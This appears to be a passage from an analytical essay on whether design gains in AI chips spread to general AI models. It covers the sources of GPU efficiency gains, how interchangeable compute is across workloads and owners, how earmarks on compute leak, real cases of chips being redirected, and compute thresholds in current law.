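| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 32 | 41% |
| Instructions that each do more arithmetic | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 to 4 nanometres | 3 | 13% |
| Skipping multiplications by zero (sparsity) | 2 | 8% |
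| Two pieces of silicon instead of one | 2 | 8% |

Dally explains the two largest factors in a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). The K20X did its deep-learning arithmetic with 32-bit numbers, and the B200 can use 4-bit ones. The energy needed for a multiplication grows with roughly the square of the number of bits, so halving the bits cuts the energy to about a quarter. The gain from instructions comes from doing more arithmetic with each one. Fetching and decoding an instruction and its data takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a single multiply-and-add takes 1.5. Nvidia therefore introduced instructions that carry out 128 operations at once, which reduced the overhead from 20 times the energy of the arithmetic to 22% of it.

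On these figures, design improvements (the number formats, the instructions and the sparsity) account for about four-fifths of the progress. That share may be too high. Dally measured manufacturing's contribution by performance per watt, but a newer process also fits more circuits into the same area, and some of the design improvements may have needed that space. He says the spacing between wires shrank by a little less than a factor of three. In two dimensions, that could fit up to nine times as many wires and components into the same area. Crediting manufacturing with a factor of nine would double its share, to about 26%.

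The 5,000-fold figure also compares different kinds of arithmetic. A 4-bit operation is less precise than a 32-bit one, and a model benefits only if it still works well with the shorter numbers. The gain from sparsity requires a network with enough zeros in the right places. Excluding the gain from number formats, the other factors multiply to a 150-fold gain.

Performance per GPU is also not one of the three quantities in the constraint model. Dally puts the improvement in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold, a quarter of the headline figure, which implies that each GPU now draws about four times as much power. Performance per unit of silicon rose about 2,500-fold, half the headline figure, because the B200 joins two large pieces of silicon into one GPU. The second piece matters even more to the gain from the H100 to the B200. An earlier version of the breakdown, in NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep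 Learning* (2023), stopped at the H100, with a 1,000-fold gain. Going by the differences between the two versions, the B200 added a factor of two from shorter numbers, two from the second piece of silicon and 1.2 from manufacturing. With only one piece, the 4.8-fold improvement would have been 2.4-fold.

*Defying Moore* supports Dally's general conclusion with a different method. Its model estimates that moving a chip from 7-nanometre to 3-nanometre manufacturing makes language models run at most 1.45 times as fast. It also presents a specialised architecture that, in its modelling, outperforms Nvidia's A100 and H100 despite using older 12-nanometre technology.

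So better designs could add much more compute without better factories. But the design gains in Dally's list came from architectural decisions, whereas AlphaChip works on layout. The largest source of past gains, smaller number formats, is also running out, because formats already down to 4 bits can't be halved many more times. Dally still expects about another tenfold improvement in hardware efficiency from better number formats, sparsity and data movement combined.

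### Whether old hardware slows the gain

A better design only affects chips that have not yet been made. Chen and colleagues observe that AI changes over months while hardware changes over years. A large stock of older machines could seriously delay the benefit of a better design if that stock were growing slowly.

If the stock of installed compute grows by a factor g in a year and nobody retires anything, the share that is new at the end of the year is 1 − 1/g. With 3.3-fold growth, about 70% is new. If a design tool made every new chip 10% better, the whole stock would end the year about 7% larger than without the tool. Retirements would raise the new share further. With growth of 30% a year, only 23% of the stock would be new, and the gain would take much longer to spread through it.

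But newly made hardware can use an older design. Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which Nvidia called the fastest product launch in its history, but that was less than a fifth of the company's data-centre revenue for the quarter. A tool that improves one company's next chip will at first affect only a small share of the hardware installed worldwide, and that share will grow as factories switch from older products to the new chip.

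The delay before the first chip limits a better design's share of installed compute more than the old machines do. At 3.3-fold annual growth, the stock of compute becomes about six times as large in the 18 months between RTL and a working chip. The machines running at the start are then only about a sixth of the total, but all the compute added during those months also uses earlier designs.

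## When compute is interchangeable between uses, and when it is not

Premise 3 is that the compute a narrow tool helps to create can serve general models. It holds for most accelerators in large data centres, since a language model and an advertisement-ranking model both rely heavily on multiplying grids of numbers. It fails completely for some other chips, and it can fail even for fast chips if they lack fast connections to one another.

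### Four kinds of fungibility

A useful measure of fungibility is the share of its value that a chip keeps when it moves from one use to another. A share of 1 means the chip loses nothing, and 0 means it is useless in its new role. Compute can move in four ways, each with its own share.

1. Between workloads on one chip: the chip's speed on the new workload, divided by the speed of an equally expensive chip made for that workload.
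2. Between owners: the fraction of the compute that somebody else can use once the owner sells it or rents it out.
3. Between scattered chips and one cluster: the speed of n chips working on a single job, divided by n times the speed of one chip.
4. Between dates: the fraction of today's idle compute that the owner can use later.

To move between workloads, a chip must support the right arithmetic and have enough memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in 2 bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. Training it commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes, because the software also stores the adjustments it is computing. That is more than five times the memory of the TPU 8t, Google's latest training chip. Memory bandwidth determines how quickly the parameters reach the arithmetic units. The chip also needs software that translates the developer's code into its instructions.

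Software matters even more when compute moves between owners. Nvidia's GPUs are programmed with its CUDA system, and code written for one company's Nvidia chips will usually run on another's. Runtime's *How CoreWeave went all-in on Nvidia to take on Big Cloud* describes CoreWeave's main business as renting out GPUs by the hour, so a chip can change users without leaving its rack. Contracts and export law, which fall under premise 4, can block a transfer that the hardware allows.

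Joining scattered chips is harder. When many chips train one model, each chip or group of chips usually works on different examples, and they exchange their adjustments after every step to keep all copies of the model the same. For a model with 100 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, one exchange involves about 200 gigabytes. If each step takes 10 seconds of arithmetic and the link carries 1 gigabyte a second, the exchange takes 200 seconds, so the chips do useful work about 5% of the time. Over a link a thousand times faster, they work 98% of the time.

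Developers can also exchange results less often. If the groups trained separately for 500 steps between exchanges, the slow link would take up 200 seconds out of every 5,200, and the chips would be busy 96% of the time. The model may learn less from each step, in which case the share of useful chip time would be lower. Inference is much less affected by slow links, because any machine or small group of machines that holds the whole model can answer a request alone.

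Compute cannot be saved for later. If an accelerator sits idle for an hour, that hour's operations are lost for good. Operators can reschedule the work instead. They can pause a training run and resume it from a saved copy, or use quiet hours at night to generate training data that can be stored until it is needed.

Moving compute from one use to another can depend on hardware, software, networking and timing all at once. For example, a company with inference servers in ten cities might offer its idle night-time hours to a developer who wants to train a language model. The servers must support the right arithmetic, have enough memory and be able to run the developer's code. The links between the cities must also be good enough, and the developer must have work ready when the hours become available.

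### Google's training and inference chips

Google split the eighth generation of its TPU into two chips. The 8t is mainly for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. The 8i is for running models and for post-training, the later stages that refine a model's behaviour. The specifications in the table come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). A petaFLOP is a thousand trillion operations.

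| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic, per second | 12.6 petaFLOP | 10.1 petaFLOP |
| Memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| Fast memory on the chip itself | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Chips in one closely linked group | 9,600 | up to 1,024 active |

A rough calculation shows how much each chip loses in the other's role. The time a job takes on one chip is at least the larger of

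- operations ÷ peak arithmetic
- bytes fetched from memory ÷ memory bandwidth

If a job performs more than about 1,930 operations for every byte it fetches, arithmetic speed limits both chips, and the 8i runs at 80% of the 8t's speed (10.1 ÷ 12.6). Below about 1,170 operations per byte, bandwidth limits both, and the 8t runs at 76% of the 8i's speed (6,528 ÷ 8,601). The two chips are equally fast at about 1,550 operations per byte.

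Training and inference tend to fall on opposite sides of that break-even point. A parameter stored in 4 bits takes up half a byte, and the chip performs two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition, for each token (a word or piece of a word). That is 4 operations per byte per token, so the chip reaches the break-even point when it processes about 390 tokens together. Training processes many thousands at once. During inference, the chip typically generates one new token per user at a time, and it must also fetch a stored record of each user's earlier text.

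So the 8t and the 8i would each lose roughly a fifth to a quarter of their speed in the other's role, if both cost the same and reached their published peaks. Gupta and Mugazambi say that both "support the full AI lifecycle" and that code for the previous TPU also runs on the new generation. The loss could be larger in a big cluster because their networks differ. Google can connect more than 134,000 of the 8t chips through a single network, whereas the 8i's network lets a message cross a group of about a thousand chips in at most seven hops, compared with 16 in the older layout. Gupta and Mugazambi give no speed for pre-training a large model on the 8i.

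Even so, the split is between stages in the life cycle of the same general models. If a tool improved only the 8i, developers of general models would still be among the main users of the improved chip.

### What happened to the mining hardware

Cryptocurrency mining provides a real test of whether compute can move between uses, because miners bought huge numbers of chips and then lost much of their reason to use them. Ethereum miners used GPUs. Their software tried one number after another, each time mixing it with 64 pieces of data read from a file of about 4 gigabytes, until the result fell below a target. Memory speed limited mining speed, so miners bought GPUs with fast memory, which neural networks also need. In 2022, Ethereum switched to a system without mining.

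CoreWeave is the best-known company to have moved from cryptocurrency mining to AI. It mined its first Ethereum block on a GPU in 2016, and at one point had the largest Ethereum operation in the United States. According to Runtime, it turned towards AI after an acquaintance asked whether it could run inference for a text adventure game. It now rents GPUs to AI developers.

Most of the mining GPUs probably didn't move to AI. PC Gamer's *Cryptominers hope they can find a second life* cites a consultancy's estimate that only 5–15% of them could be adapted, since only some high-end models were suitable. Mining companies could switch more easily than their chips could, and those that switched also bought a lot of new hardware. One miner, Hive, spent $66 million on Nvidia GPUs for its new business, and CoreWeave had raised $12.9 billion in debt secured on its assets by the end of 2024, as Fortune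 (2025) reports.

Nvidia also sold cards that were only for mining, and tests of one show which losses software can repair. In *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, Xing (2025) tested the CMP 170HX, which shares its core architecture with the A100, a leading AI chip of its time. The card's memory is fast, at 1,493 gigabytes a second, but holds only 8 gigabytes. Its link to the rest of the computer carries only about 1 gigabyte a second. The card is also very slow at fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step.

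Xing got around the slow instruction by changing the software to multiply and add separately. This made the card's 32-bit arithmetic more than 15 times as fast, and language models ran more than three times as fast at some levels of precision. But software cannot add memory or widen the link. At 2 bytes per parameter, 8 gigabytes holds at most 4 billion parameters, and in the earlier example a link of 1 gigabyte a second left the chips idle 95% of the time. The card can therefore run small language models but is very poorly suited to a training cluster. The speedups come from one researcher's test of one card, but the memory and link limits are hardware specifications.

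Bitcoin mining chips can't be used for AI work, which requires multiplying grids of numbers. Their circuits perform only one function, SHA-256, which scrambles data in a fixed way. *Bitcoin Mining Was Supposed to Be Dead, Then AI Compute Changed Everything* (ABC Money, 2026) describes miners removing these chips and selling them for scrap or second-hand. The substations, cooling systems, permits and long-term electricity contracts remain and can serve GPUs. The data-centre developer AiOnX is paying $500 million for a large stake in the Bitcoin miner Genesis Digital Assets and plans to convert its sites into AI data centres, according to *A top data center provider is spending $500 million* (Amir, 2026).

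A narrow tool that improved only Bitcoin chips would therefore fail premise 3, at least directly. It could still help AI indirectly, because factories and power stations can switch between uses more easily than finished chips can. If the tool made Bitcoin chips smaller or more efficient, and miners used the savings to buy less rather than to mine more, the spare wafers and electricity could go to AI. But miners compete for a fixed flow of coins, so they would probably spend the savings on more mining.

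### Export chips, phones and built-in models

Nvidia designed the H20, a derivative of the H100, to comply with American limits on chip exports to China. At 16-bit precision, it has about 15% of the H100's peak arithmetic speed, but it has more memory (96 gigabytes compared with 80) and more memory bandwidth (4.0 terabytes a second compared with 3.35). By the calculation used for the TPUs, the H20 would run at about 15% of the H100's speed when arithmetic is the limit and at up to 119% when bandwidth is. It is therefore weak for pre-training but strong for generating text, and its arithmetic speed alone greatly understates its usefulness for general models.

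A phone chip has circuits for neural networks too, and a good phone can run a small language model. But training a model in the usual way takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a phone with 12 gigabytes can't train even a model with 1 billion parameters that way. If it could, sending the model's adjustments over a home connection of 100 megabits a second would take 160 seconds for every exchange. Phones also spend most of the day on battery power, and each one has a different owner. A better phone chip gives more people access to small general models, but it adds almost nothing to the compute available for training large ones.

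The start-up Taalas makes chips with a particular model hard-wired into the silicon. Such a chip runs its model very quickly because it doesn't have to fetch the parameters from separate memory. It can't switch to a different model, so it is about as specialised as a chip can be. But if the model is a language model, the chip can translate, write code and answer questions. Its compute is interchangeable between the tasks that model can do and almost useless for anything else, and the chip loses value as soon as a much better model appears.

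### Specialised chips and general models

As the built-in model shows, a specialised chip, which performs few kinds of calculation, need not run a narrow model, which performs few kinds of task. A general model's range comes from its parameters, which the chip handles only as numbers to store and multiply. A chip that only multiplied grids of numbers could, with some help from an ordinary processor, run a model that does almost any kind of office work.

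Specialising chips can favour general models. The largest language models are transformers, networks that process text by comparing its tokens with one another. Most of their work is matrix multiplication, which suits modern accelerators. Some narrow systems suit them less well. Recommendation systems, for example, spend much of their time looking up entries scattered through huge tables. Google's 8t chip has special circuits for such lookups, called SparseCores, but Google replaced them in the 8i with a circuit that speeds up text generation. A tool that helped engineers specialise chips further in this direction would raise the share of the gain that general models can use.

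Some argue more broadly that computing is becoming less interchangeable. For decades, ordinary CPUs improved so quickly that a specialised chip had little time to pay for itself before the next CPU caught up. Now that CPUs are improving more slowly, buyers with enough demand order chips for their own kind of work, while everyone else stays on CPUs. Each group also has less reason to pay for hardware that the others could use.

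Prytkova and Vannuccini (2020), in *On the Basis of Brain*, model chip design as a trade-off between flexibility (the variety of software a chip can run) and speed and energy efficiency. They expect one of two outcomes: either a new platform chip combines conventional and AI processors and appeals to most buyers, or no single chip satisfies enough of them and the industry splits into smaller markets with dedicated chips. The outcome depends on technical progress, how well software works across different hardware, and what buyers want.

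If the industry did break up, a design gain might stay in the market where it began, so a better chip for drones or hearing aids might do nothing for language models. But this weakens premise 3 only if the gain is in one of those smaller markets. The tools discussed so far have worked on accelerators for data centres, the market that serves general models. Prytkova and Vannuccini themselves point out that neural networks are unusual because a single type of program has many distinct uses. Combined demand from those uses can support a specialised chip that would be far too expensive to make for just one.

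The more serious doubt is whether today's hardware will suit future ideas. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Neural networks lost this lottery for a long time. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs were badly suited to running them. Then researchers tried GPUs, which companies had built for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

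That episode supports fungibility, because hardware made for games turned out to suit AI. Hooker warns that further specialisation makes such accidents less likely. One of her examples is capsule networks, image-recognition networks meant to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on CPUs, but their unusual operations run very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Chip companies also have reason to be conservative. Hooker cites estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and makes economic sense only if it stays in use for more than three years. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the same concern to generative AI, where chips optimised for transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token.

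So premise 3 is safest for general models that resemble today's. If a future general model depended on operations that current accelerators handle badly, much of the existing stock could lose its value for that purpose. The lottery also makes this less likely soon, since developers with billions of dollars of accelerators have a strong reason to look for models that run well on them. Hardware also sometimes adapts to new kinds of models. Hooker noted in 2020 that chips gained little when many of a network's connections were removed, but the first designs to address this were already on the market, and she expected later generations to do more. The twofold gain that Dally credits to sparsity comes from this kind of change.

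### What inference chips add to general capability

Some accelerators are good only at inference. These can help make general AI more capable as well as more widespread, because developers now use inference in several ways to improve their models.

Developers can use one model to generate training data for another. The first model produces worked solutions or conversations, a program or a person discards the bad ones, and the second model trains on the rest. Nearly all the computing in the first stage is inference. This stage also suits scattered chips, because each chip can generate its share of the examples without exchanging data with the others.

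Reinforcement learning, AlphaChip's training method, also works on language models. Each attempt the model makes at a problem is inference, and the training steps come between attempts. Suppose attempts take 80% of the time and training steps 20%. If better inference chips doubled the speed of the attempts, the whole process would be 1 ÷ (0.8/2 + 0.2), or about 1.67, times as fast. Google evidently has this use in mind for the 8i, which Gupta and Mugazambi describe as optimised for post-training. They also say Google built the new TPUs to let millions of agents practise in simulated environments.

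After each round of training, the developer has to load the changed parameters onto the inference chips that make the next attempts. The 8i can accept new parameters, but some inference chips have theirs permanently built in. Those chips could be used to generate data for other models, but not for this kind of training of their own model.

Inference chips that produce tokens more cheaply also make it affordable for a finished model to reason for longer, without further training. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to solve harder problems when they can write more steps.

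A chip that can only answer users' questions can still increase the compute available for training. Suppose a company has 100 flexible accelerators and uses 60 to serve users and 40 for training. If it buys inference-only chips to serve users, it can move the 60 to training, which raises its training compute from 40 accelerators to 100. In practice, demand from users might grow and keep some of the 60 busy. Testing only whether a new chip can train a general model would miss this effect, because the effect depends on whether the chips being replaced can be put to other uses.

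### Chips made less interchangeable on purpose

If compute is fungible because of how engineers build chips, they could try to design chips that are less useful for some purposes. Nvidia has done this for commercial reasons. In 2021, it began selling gaming cards with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and slowed it down, so that miners would leave the cards to gamers.

Nvidia's mining limiter lasted about a year. Mining programs first recovered around 70% of the cards' full speed, and one of them used the remaining capacity to mine a second currency. Then NiceHash released software that removed the restriction on almost all the affected cards. *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* (Tom's Hardware) tested the software on an RTX 3080 Ti and found that the mining rate rose from 77 million attempts a second to about 108 million. The software did not work on two cards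 with a newer version of the limiter.

The restrictions on the mining-only CMP 170HX were harder to remove. Xing recovered much of the card's arithmetic performance but couldn't restore the missing memory or widen the narrow link. A restriction lasts longer when the chip physically lacks a capability than when software disables it.

A limiter that allowed narrow AI but blocked general AI would be much harder to make than one that blocked mining. Ethereum mining has a distinctive pattern of memory reads, but a protein model and a language model can both be transformers, and a chip cannot distinguish them from single multiplications. Frontier general models usually differ from other models in size, since developers train them on thousands of chips at once. The more promising restrictions therefore target the third kind of fungibility, the ability to combine many chips into one cluster.

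RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed hardware in which each chip would have fast connections only to a limited set of other chips. The owner of such a set could run models on it and train small ones, but couldn't join it to many other sets to train a very large model at full speed.

The proposal has several weaknesses. Developers can train over slow connections if they exchange results less often. In the earlier example, exchanging results every 500 steps raised the share of time spent on useful work from 5% to 96%, and a limit on fast connections wouldn't prevent that unless it made the remaining connections extremely slow. Inference needs only small groups of chips, so a restricted set could still generate training data, make attempts for reinforcement learning or run many copies of a general model trained elsewhere. The limit would also hinder harmless projects that need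 large clusters, such as some scientific simulations, and wouldn't affect the unrestricted chips already in use.

The owner could also tamper with the chip, having it in hand and perhaps years to work on it. The failure of Nvidia's mining limiter is an imperfect guide, because Nvidia was only trying to influence which customers bought its gaming cards, and a government might pay for much stronger protection. But unlocking a cluster of AI chips would also be worth far more than the few dollars a day from mining.

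A limit on the number of chips also weakens as chips improve. Suppose the limit is 256 chips, each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40% of that capacity. Together, the chips would perform about 10¹⁷ useful operations a second. OpenAI's GPT-3, a leading language model in 2020, took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train, which these chips could complete in about five weeks. If a design tool helped double the performance of each chip, 256 of the new chips could do it in half the time. To keep the restriction equally strict, a regulator would have to limit total performance, so that the permitted number of chips fell with each new generation.

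## Who controls the extra compute and what they spend it on

Premise 4 is that the owners of the extra compute use it for general models. Most data-centre accelerators are suitable for this, but they can also rank advertisements, forecast the weather or look for patterns in share prices. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on who owns the chips, what the owners want, and whether any promise or law restricts them.

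Owners differ in how involved they are in general AI. Google makes a chip-design tool, the chips and a general model. Nvidia sells chips to customers who decide what to run on them. A hospital or a weather service might want compute only for narrow work.

### A company with its own tool, chips and general model

Google's managers decide who uses its TPUs, so a better TPU can benefit general AI without being sold. Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer of Google's parent company, said at a conference in March that about half of the company's machine-learning compute for 2026, or slightly more, would go to Google Cloud (Alphabet, 2026). She also said that the company moves TPU capacity to wherever it is needed.

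On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked how the company divides compute when there isn't enough. Chief executive Sundar Pichai replied that the company starts with what Google DeepMind needs to train frontier models, then turns to long-range plans for Search, YouTube and Cloud.

So general models get compute first at Google. It is less clear who would get the extra compute from a better chip. If DeepMind already had everything it needed, the extra would go to lower-priority users who were still short. In April those seem to have included Cloud's customers, since Pichai said that Cloud would have earned more if Google could have met demand. But AI researchers rarely run out of uses for compute, so DeepMind would probably take some of the extra.

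Compute that stays in Google's older businesses may also end up running a general model. Ranking and pricing advertisements used to be a good example of narrow AI, but Philipp Schindler, the chief business officer, said on the same call that Google was deploying Gemini across its advertising systems, including the one that sets bids for advertisers.

IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that by mid-2026, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had each narrowed Google's lead in combining chips, power and models. The first chip in Meta's planned series trains ranking and recommendation models, the next handles both ranking and generative AI, and the last two run generative AI.

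### A seller whose customers decide

Google also supplies TPUs to other companies, including Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Gemini. In October 2025, Anthropic announced plans to use up to one million TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars that would bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026 (*Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*). In April 2026, it agreed to take multiple gigawatts more, starting in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). If AlphaChip or AlphaEvolve has made those TPUs better, Claude benefits as well as Gemini.

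A seller could refuse such customers, but that would do little unless its competitors refused them too. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs as well as on TPUs.

Some customers use TPUs for other purposes. Pichai named the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the robot maker Boston Dynamics among TPU users. Google doesn't publish how much TPU capacity goes to each kind of customer, so outsiders can't calculate the share that serves general models, though the Anthropic deals suggest it is large.

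The seller also knows less about how customers use chips once they leave its own buildings. It may know only where it sent them, whereas a cloud provider at least knows how many chips a customer is renting and for how long. Google is starting to deliver TPUs to a few customers' own data centres, with most of the revenue due in 2027. The chip company Broadcom will likewise supply TPUs for part of Anthropic's new capacity, according to Google Cloud (2026).

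### An owner who wants only narrow work

Suppose a weather service with no interest in general AI replaces its 100 chips with chips that are 10% faster at the same price. If its forecasts need a fixed amount of compute, it needs only about 91 of the new chips. When chips are scarce, the seller can offer the other nine to another buyer, who may be training a language model.

The weather service might instead decide to run more detailed forecasts, now that compute is cheaper. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. With an elasticity of ε, the number of chips it buys is

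chips = 100 × 1.1^(ε − 1)

| Elasticity | Compute used | Chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 105 | 95 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 115 | 105 |

The service frees chips for others only if its elasticity is below 1. Above 1, it buys more chips and leaves fewer for others. The elasticity probably varies a lot between narrow uses. A hospital that already analyses every scan has little reason to buy more compute, while a trading firm might always want more to improve its forecasts.

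The calculation also assumes that there are buyers waiting for the spare chips. In late 2026 there usually are, because TSMC can't make enough chips to meet demand. If there were a glut, the factory would make fewer chips.

### Why earmarks leak

An owner might promise to use certain chips only for narrow work, but the economics of foreign aid gives a reason to doubt that such an earmark would achieve much. Suppose a donor gives a government money for ten schools it already planned to build. The government builds them with the donor's money and spends its own on roads. The donor can inspect every school and confirm that the government kept its promise, but the gift has in effect paid for the roads.

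The same can happen with compute. Suppose an owner has 100 units and prefers to use 40% for narrow work and 60% for general models. It then receives 20 more units, all earmarked for narrow work. It now wants 48 of its 120 units for narrow work, so it uses the 20 new units and 28 of the old ones. The other 72 old units go to general models, so the split is the same as it would have been without the earmark.

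The earmark changes the split only if it covers more units than the owner wanted to spend on narrow work in total. For E extra units, that means

E > 0.4 × (100 + E), or E > 40 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 67

| Extra units, all earmarked | Narrow use | General use | General use without an earmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 48 | 72 | 72 |
| 50 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| 67 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 120 |

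In the last row, the earmark holds general use 20 units below what the owner would have chosen. But general use still rises from 60 units to 100, because the earmark leaves all the old chips available for it. It can't rise further through this channel, since the earmark covers every new chip.

For an owner who prefers to spend a share s of its compute on narrow work, the threshold is 100 × s ÷ (1 − s) units. That is about 11 units when s is 10%, and 400 when s is 80%. A smaller earmark is therefore enough to matter for an owner who cares mostly about general models, while an earmark rarely matters for one who would have done mostly narrow work anyway.

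The example assumes the owner always wants the same split. If it needed exactly 40 units for narrow work, the first 40 earmarked units would all leak, and general use would reach 100 sooner. If it already had all the compute it wanted for general models, nothing would leak, but this seems unlikely for any company now building such models, since these companies keep ordering more chips.

Earmarking chips for narrow work can also increase the owner's supply of unrestricted chips by freeing up money. An owner that was about to buy chips for narrow work can cancel the order when the earmarked chips arrive and buy unrestricted chips instead. This can happen even if the earmarked chips physically can't do any other work.

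Governments don't always behave as this theory predicts. Money often stays where it lands, which economists call the flypaper effect. *The Flypaper Effect* (Hines and Thaler, 1995) reviews evidence that local public spending in American towns rises by only 5 to 10 cents when residents become a dollar richer, but by much more when the local government receives a one-dollar grant. In theory, the two should have similar effects, because the government could respond to the grant by cutting taxes.

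The evidence on aid is mixed. Pack and Pack found that aid to Indonesia mostly went where donors intended, but that the Dominican Republic diverted a large part of its aid. Van de Walle and Mu (2007), in *Fungibility and the Flypaper Effect of Project Aid*, studied a project to repair rural roads in Vietnam. Local authorities repaired fewer roads than the funding was meant to cover but built more new ones, so the money diverted from repairs was still spent on roads.

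Compute might likewise stay where it was first allocated if an organisation keeps it in separate pools. A university's climate researchers may have their own cluster, staff and grant, and nobody has the authority to take their machines. The flypaper effect should be much weaker at a company such as Google. Ashkenazi said her team checks very often whether to move resources between businesses, and wants to leave as little compute idle as possible.

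### Compute that changed purpose

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of general models, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to predict market movements. After founding an AI company in 2019, High-Flyer built a cluster of 1,100 GPUs for about 200 million yuan. Two years later, it invested 1 billion yuan in Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs (于, *The Madness of High-Flyer*, 2023).

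The engineers designed Fire-Flyer 2 mainly for smaller models, because popular models at the time had under 1 billion parameters (An, Bi and colleagues, *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, 2024). They therefore chose a cheaper version of the A100 with slower connections between cards. Fire-Flyer 2's servers had about 83% of the performance of Nvidia's own at 60% of the price. The team left room for NVLink bridges, which join pairs of GPUs with a much faster link, and added them when large language models arrived. According to *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024), DeepSeek trained its programming models partly on servers with eight A100s joined in pairs by such bridges. That matches the layout of Fire-Flyer 2, so DeepSeek probably used that cluster.

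High-Flyer seems to have built its clusters partly to explore general AI, not only for trading. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both High-Flyer and DeepSeek, told Yu that trading alone would have needed only "a few cards" and that he was mainly curious about what AI could do. Fortune (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, also describes his purchases from 2021 as a side project in AI. However, WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* gives financial analysis as the clusters' purpose, and Liang gave his version just as he was launching DeepSeek, when it suited him to seem far-sighted. Still, 10,000 GPUs seem excessive for a trading firm of that period, and the space left for the bridges suggests that his engineers were already thinking about larger models.

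So High-Flyer probably didn't violate any earmark. Its case is better evidence of how few obstacles a narrow business faces in moving to a general model. The fund paid for the chips, the engineers added some connectors, and nobody outside the company had to approve the change. Liang said High-Flyer's research budget would help pay for DeepSeek, so the fund could redirect its money as easily as its hardware.

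Tesla is a clearer case of one company's chips being redirected to another. In December 2023, an internal Nvidia memo described sending 12,000 H100s meant for Tesla to X, Elon Musk's social media company. In exchange, Tesla would get 12,000 that X had ordered for January and June, according to Reuters' *Musk asks Nvidia to ship AI chips booked for Tesla to X* (2024), which cites CNBC. Tesla wanted the chips for training driving software, while X was working closely with xAI, which makes the general model Grok.

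Bloomberg's *Musk gives explanation for why chips diverted from Tesla to X* (2024) reports that Musk confirmed he had diverted chips to X and xAI, and said that Tesla had nowhere to switch them on. Going by the figure in Data Center Dynamics, the diverted chips equaled about a third of the 35,000 H100s that Tesla was running the following April. But if the exchange went ahead as the memo described, Tesla got the same number of chips later. If Musk's explanation is right, the diversion did little harm to Tesla's driving software and gave general AI some months of computing on chips that would otherwise have sat in a warehouse.

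The objections came from people concerned about Tesla's shareholders. In August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Tesla's board to investigate Musk's possible conflicts of interest (Carlson, 2024, *Sen. Elizabeth Warren asks Tesla's board to probe Elon Musk's potential conflicts*). She could raise this complaint because Tesla and xAI had different owners, so a single company that moved chips from its driving project to its chatbot would not face the same objection.

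Compute reached a general model by a different route at Ricursive Intelligence. The company set out to design chips and needed a language model for its design platform. Its *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes how it trained one from scratch and then released a general-purpose variant. TrustList's *Ripple-65B Preview* (2026) gives the release date as 4 November 2026.

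The model has 65 billion parameters, and Ricursive Intelligence says it cost $32 million in total to develop. The company also claims that the model beats every other American model with downloadable weights, including some many times its size, on a test of programming tasks. Nobody seems to have independently checked the cost or the score. Because the weights are public, Ricursive Intelligence no longer controls what people use the model for.

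The company had already talked about speeding up the path to artificial superintelligence in its launch announcement, according to a copy of the press release (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). Its engineers planned the model for Nvidia hardware, so the model didn't depend on a chip the company had designed. The case shows that a company can spend compute on a general model purely to get a narrow job done, so earmarking the compute for chip design would still have allowed the whole training run.

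### What the law limits in late 2026

A cap on general work would be stricter than an earmark, which only sets a minimum for narrow work. If the owner in the worked example could use no more than 60 units for general models, all of the extra compute would have to go to narrow work. The cap would have to count old chips as well as new ones and apply to every owner, because an owner that had reached its limit could otherwise rent its spare chips to one that hadn't.

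No country is known to have a cap of this kind in force. Keep The Future Human proposes capping training at 10²⁷ operations for a model and running it at 10²⁰ operations a second. Existing laws use compute to decide which developers have extra duties.

| Rule | What triggers it | Main duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ training operations | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
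| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ training operations | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ training operations | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ training operations, or a cluster capable of 10²⁰ a second | Report to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
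| US proposal on cloud customers | A foreign customer trains a large model | Cloud provider identifies the customer and reports the training | Proposed in January 2024, apparently never final |

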